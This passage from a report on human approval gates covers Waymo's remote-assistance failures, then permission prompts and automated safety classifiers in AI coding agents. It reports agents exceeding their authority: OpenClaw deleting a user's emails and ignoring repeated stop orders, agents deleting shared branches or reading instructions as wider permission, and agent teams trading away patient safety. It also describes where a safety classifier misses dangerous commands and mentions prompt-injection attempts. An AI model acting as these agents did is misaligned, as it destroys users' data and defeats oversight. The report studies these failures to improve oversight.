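The senator's report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or that the connection was too slow, but neither looks like a strong explanation. The licence concern applies to Waymo's overseas agents, who make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local licence, whereas this agent was in Michigan. Waymo gives an average delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. An unusually long delay remains possible, and the NTSB would have the data to check it.

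### A recall for a different fault

A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they were passing school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a fault in the car's own decision-making software. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive the car on to get it out of the way. The behaviour first appeared with an August 2025 software release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

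In both failures, a robotaxi stops for a school bus and then passes it, so they look identical from the outside. The software misjudged the situation by itself in one, and a person gave it a wrong answer in the other. The correction described in the recall stops the car from giving priority to moving out of the way, which would not address a mistaken "No".

By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a regulator's email to the company (Topka, 2025). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that Waymo refused, and that the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation.

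In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says that it has received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the violation.

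The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The record so far shows that a wrong answer preceded the violation, but not what caused that answer or how many of the other incidents involved remote staff.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Asking a second agent about every doubtful "no" would also give remote staff more questions to answer. On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin incident, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and then wait for the answer. During the power cut, remote staff could not answer these requests fast enough.

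Waymo (2026) gave the times and volumes in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signal failures appear, and cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
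| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car was classed as unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining stops, fewer than 64, somebody had to collect the car, including some cars that were parked out of the way. Waymo also knows of two cars that police, fire or other emergency staff moved by hand.

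The 1,593 stops, almost two per car, include many that had nothing to do with dark signals, such as stops in heavy traffic and behind other stationary vehicles, so the total doesn't measure how often a car waited at a dark signal. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings would therefore not give a meaningful failure rate.

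Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the delays, and considered several possible causes. The power cut might have broken the wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff suggested, or the staff might have had more requests than they could handle and a poor system for sorting and assigning them. Waymo later confirmed the excess of requests, but not whether poor sorting made the delays worse.

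Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is blocking car B, answering B achieves nothing until A has moved, so a queue that treats every car separately wastes some of the staff's time. The person answering would need to see the whole jam to know which car to answer first.

### Overload without a mismatch

In Waymo's account, the waiting cars in San Francisco had stopped at dark traffic signals to wait for confirmation from staff. A queue formed because requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them. This would have happened even if both sides had had perfect information about what each car was doing, so a clearer display of the plan or version numbers on plans would not have helped.

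Fewer questions, faster answers or a better way to wait can all help against overload. Waymo mainly reduced the number of questions. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff of a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals so that they can react sooner. In the blog post, Waymo explains that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it began operating and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

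When staff mark a blackout region, they replace many small decisions with one large one. A mistake at a single junction may let one car cross when it shouldn't, but a wrongly drawn region affects every car inside it. Drawing the region therefore deserves more care than any of the confirmations it replaces, and staff have time for that care because they draw it only once.

The third remedy concerns what a vehicle does by default while it waits. One car can reasonably stand still, but dozens standing in junctions obstruct traffic, including ambulances. Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve to be classified as highly automated, because such a system should be able to reach a safe state without help. For a drone, the equivalent of pulling over might be to land in a field the operator approved before take-off.

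Overload can also lead to answers that don't match the situation on the street. A question that waits several minutes in a queue may be out of date, for example because the power is back or a police officer has started directing traffic. A hurried person is also more likely to answer without looking properly. Neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post reports such errors in San Francisco. The Austin record doesn't mention how busy the agent was, so there is no basis for attributing the mistaken "No" to overload.

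The first five hours of the outage are perhaps the most useful part of the record for anyone planning a test. From noon until about 17:00, traffic lights were out, but the confirmations caused no notable trouble. The confirmation gate would therefore have passed a power-cut trial that ended at 16:00.

### What investigations can establish

A single well-documented accident can prove that a mechanism is real. At Überlingen, two workable plans produced a collision because each aircraft followed a different one, and the recordings let investigators trace the failure almost second by second.

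Überlingen is harder to dismiss as a freak event because the same mechanism had led to a near miss a year and a half earlier. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board received correct TCAS advisories while a trainee air traffic controller gave one of them a conflicting instruction. According to Albright, the pilots saw each other and the aircraft missed by 35 feet. It was therefore evident before the Überlingen collision that an instruction from the ground could defeat the coordinated advice.

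Two cases aren't enough to calculate a rate, which also requires a count of the occasions on which the same thing could have happened. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen school-bus incidents in Austin by January 2026. The failure rate would be about 2.4% if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses by then, but about 0.024% if they had met 100,000. The share of incidents that involved a wrong answer from remote staff is also unknown. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often those staff make mistakes.

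Claims Journal also quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as confident that the company's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the robotaxi. But that comparison covers only one bus, which came to the NTSB's attention only because a Waymo car was among the vehicles that passed it illegally. A fair test would choose a sample of buses beforehand and count every vehicle that encountered them.

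Gates that work leave even less evidence, because nobody investigates when a remote agent correctly answers "yes" and the car stays stopped while the children board. The files therefore can't show how many bad actions a gate prevented or whether a system without one would have done worse. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals crossed in San Francisco is a rare record of successes, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings involved a human answer.

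Evidence about what people believed is also uneven. At Überlingen, microphones recorded the Tupolev crew arguing over the two instructions, but investigators had only the air traffic controller's statement that he had not noticed the Boeing's message. The BFU consequently asked for microphones at controllers' workstations and for equipment that can replay exactly what was on their screens, including the settings they had chosen. An operator of a drone team could easily make the same kind of record by saving the screen with every approval. Without it, an investigator can establish that someone pressed "approve" but may never find out which plan that person was looking at.

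## Permission prompts in AI software agents

Accident investigators rarely know how often an approval step worked. Records are better for software agents, because the program that asks for permission can log every request and answer. Most published figures concern one product, Claude Code, and come from Anthropic, which sells it. There is less independent research, but it provides a partial check on Anthropic's figures.

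### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The gate is a pause before the program acts. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A programmer who asked it to repair the rescue service's mapping software might have to approve running the tests, installing a missing component and changing a settings file within a few minutes.

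Other systems prompt the user less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter the agents' permissions. They also need approval for every computing job they submit, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

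Frequent permission requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

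### The automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. A second language model, the classifier, now reviews actions that the user would otherwise have had to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation describe the order of the checks:

1. The user's own rules come first. If a rule forbids an action or requires a prompt, Anthropic applies it before the classifier runs.
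2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and undo later.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

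The classifier follows fixed instructions for interpreting an action and judging whether the user has authorised it. More than twenty default rules block actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security and interfering with jobs the agent didn't start. Organisations can edit these rules and name the places they trust. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

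The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad command. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier's quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it has no way to ask the user, it stops.

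This return to manual approval puts the user in the position of Dekker and Woods's air traffic controllers. It happens after the agent has repeatedly tried things it shouldn't, when the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. The approval request needs to show the blocked attempts as well as the next command.

Auto mode can also cause mode confusion. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, explains that the starting mode depends on the software version, the user's settings and any launch options. A project's own settings file cannot turn auto mode on, and if auto mode is requested but unavailable, the session starts in Manual. Like the operator of a Patriot battery, a user who mistakes the mode may wrongly expect the system to wait for approval before it acts.

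A rule the user wrote can have different effects in different modes. In Manual mode, a rule that allows every Python command lets them all run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches back to Manual mode.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

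The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were caught only by the check and 6 only by people, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

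If either a person or the check could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check therefore raises the share caught by about half a percentage point, but requires that person to answer every prompt.

The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's results, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. The figure for the two together is a calculation, because nobody tested people who knew that software was also checking, and such people might have looked less carefully.

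Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but part of the fall could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap. If fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, they would have made up a larger share of the late group.

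### How far to trust the result

Because there were so many testers, chance has little effect on the human rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. The study's design raises more important doubts.

The testers had none of their own code at risk. Programmers who could lose a year's work have a stronger reason to stop a destructive command, so the experiment may underestimate how often they would catch one. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. One planted command per session may also be more than a programmer sees in a month of ordinary work, and people tend to miss problems more often when they are rare.

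Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and the check's builders had tuned it to block dangerous commands. The report of the experiment does not include false-alarm rates for either side, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands. The low rate of false alarms on staff activity makes this less of a worry, but those figures come from a different test.

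An earlier test used 52 harder cases collected by Anthropic, all real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Such actions are hard to recognise because they look like reasonable attempts to help. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

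Anthropic compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. These percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flag in each mode. If each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.5%. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

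The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode's check could stop a harmless-looking software package that secretly copies out the user's data.

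### Rejecting is different from catching

Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for single actions and 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but rejection rates don't measure how many errors people catch.

Users with the same rejection rate can differ in how many dangerous commands they catch. Suppose 2 of every 100 commands are dangerous. A user who refuses both, along with one harmless command, has a rejection rate of 3%, and so does a user who refuses three harmless commands and approves both dangerous ones. Similarly, if 10 of every 100 plans had a serious fault, a user who rejected 39 plans at random would catch about four of the faulty ones.

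People also reject plans for reasons other than errors, such as preferring another approach or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code most often stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), and turning down one of these approaches is a normal part of planning.

Other data suggest that users are more involved in planning than in execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and attributed roughly 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions to people. A language model attributed the decisions based on transcripts.

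An agent can take bad actions even when its plan is good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Olson and Sarter's pilots had similar trouble when automation carried out sound instructions in an unexpected way. To find out whether people catch more faults in plans than in single actions, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a plan for one group and in a single action for another.

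There is little independent research on how people respond to permission prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that studies of how developers guide agents offer limited insight into how developers respond to permission requests while an agent is running.

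### Setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission policies written by users, a middle option between approving a plan and approving each action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

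One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Requests per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
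| Model refers doubtful actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Own rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a request was made, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already done the checking. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between this group and the first group was statistically reliable.

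The second group's results show how a good automated check can lose its advantage when people make the final decision. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check usually sends a blocked action back to the agent instead, so a hurried user has fewer chances to approve it.

Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. This could be because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, the descriptions used plain language, and the session lasted only about eleven minutes. The studies also counted different things, since an unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which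 nobody had asked it to do but many may have welcomed.

### What experienced users do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

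Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used for vehicles, these users move from management by consent towards management by exception. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions are also weak evidence of safety monitoring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare different people at different stages. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

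### Supporting the person instead

Anthropic's figures seem to support taking people out of most approvals. Mitchell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. A person who only approves the work gets less practice at doing it, and so becomes worse at noticing when the agent does it badly.

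They add that unread approvals can also make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading them, and developers count those approvals as success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check.

Some proposed remedies change the software, and others change the workplace. Developers could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, show related actions as one batch, or ask users at an important moment what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could limit the length of shifts, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. Anthropic did this once per tester in its experiment. An employer could do it every month and give reviewers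 a break after they miss an error.

On this view, the 13.6% measures how people perform with a poor interface that interrupts them dozens of times, nearly always with harmless requests, not how they could perform with ten well-prepared requests a day. The fall from 17% to 5% supports this argument as much as it supports replacing the person, since it shows that the same task gets harder as prompts accumulate.

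Even so, 17% is low for people who had seen few prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Mitchell and colleagues offer no experiment showing that their remedies help users of coding agents catch more dangerous commands. Some of their evidence comes from very different activities, such as writing essays with AI. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They answer the objection that better tools will be enough by arguing that no interface can fix a shift that is too long.

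Some of these remedies can be combined with an automated check. If software checks the routine commands, the user has more time to review plans and the few actions that are hard to undo. However, the user also sees less of the ordinary work, and Mitchell and colleagues expect supervisors to lose their skill this way.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, believed that an AI agent would wait for her approval when it no longer would. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts collected by Willison (2026).

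The agent had followed this instruction on a small practice inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to handle at once. The software shortened the older part of the conversation, which is called compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

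This is a plan mismatch over approval. Yue thought each deletion was a proposal awaiting an answer, but the agent's working record no longer included the instruction to ask first. Both had started with that instruction, and Yue received no message that the agent had lost it.

The evidence consists mainly of Yue's own account and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "reportedly" tried to delete the emails. Yue also diagnosed the cause herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had previously removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have contributed to the agent's behavior.

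Whatever the cause, the instruction to wait existed only as text in the conversation. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not an enforced limit. A rule in the surrounding program would have survived compaction, because the program checks it before each action regardless of what is in the model's context. Claude Code's "ask" rules work this way, as does the rule in *PegasusAI Studio* that every job submission needs approval. A stop command also needs a route outside the conversation, so that it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a message.

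The practice inbox was too small to reveal the problem. A better trial would fill the conversation until it is compacted, then check whether the agent still asks for permission.

### Permission read too widely

An agent can also retain an instruction but interpret it more broadly than the user meant. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a software project) from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, which might belong to someone else. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had likewise treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

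The automated check makes the same kind of error. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants the proposed changes tidied, but hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

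Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant by "clean up", while software has to infer it. The 1,053-tester experiment couldn't measure this advantage because its planted commands were dangerous whatever the testers intended, so knowing their own intentions was little help in spotting the commands.

Standing permissions can spread in the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent search a sales folder and, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow". The permission covers all use of the file tool, not just searches of that folder. The agent later uses it to read private files elsewhere, then sends them out with an email tool that the user has also approved. Every step is permitted, though the user never agreed to the result. The paper proposes a system called Conleash, which records the folder as part of the approval and asks the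 user again when the agent tries to leave it.

### Teams of agents

When one agent delegates work to another, it can also pass on authority that the user never gave. The second agent receives its task where a user's instruction would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks each task when an agent delegates it, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the work comes back, but can then only add a warning.

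Teams of agents also give a person more to supervise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of concern. Letting agents approve each other's work would leave the person less to review, but an experiment published in November 2026 suggests that agent approval alone is not enough.

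*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

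The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could achieve both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives a minimum of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

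Teams usually chose less safety than single agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

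Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the fault when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with similar testing, discovery and repair. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task.

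Requiring approval inside the team did not reliably help. In some versions, a programmer could finish a part only after another agent or the manager had approved it, but this did not work consistently even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A rule that programmers must refer safety concerns to the manager did not work consistently either. Such a rule has no effect if nobody runs the test that would reveal the concern.

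The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with the power to change any part. In the drone search, the equivalent would be a program that checks the whole map after every change of plan and can send a drone to an important sector that no drone is searching.

The experiment covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested the program and fixed its faults. No human had to approve the finished program, so the experiment doesn't show whether an approver would have noticed the untreated patients.
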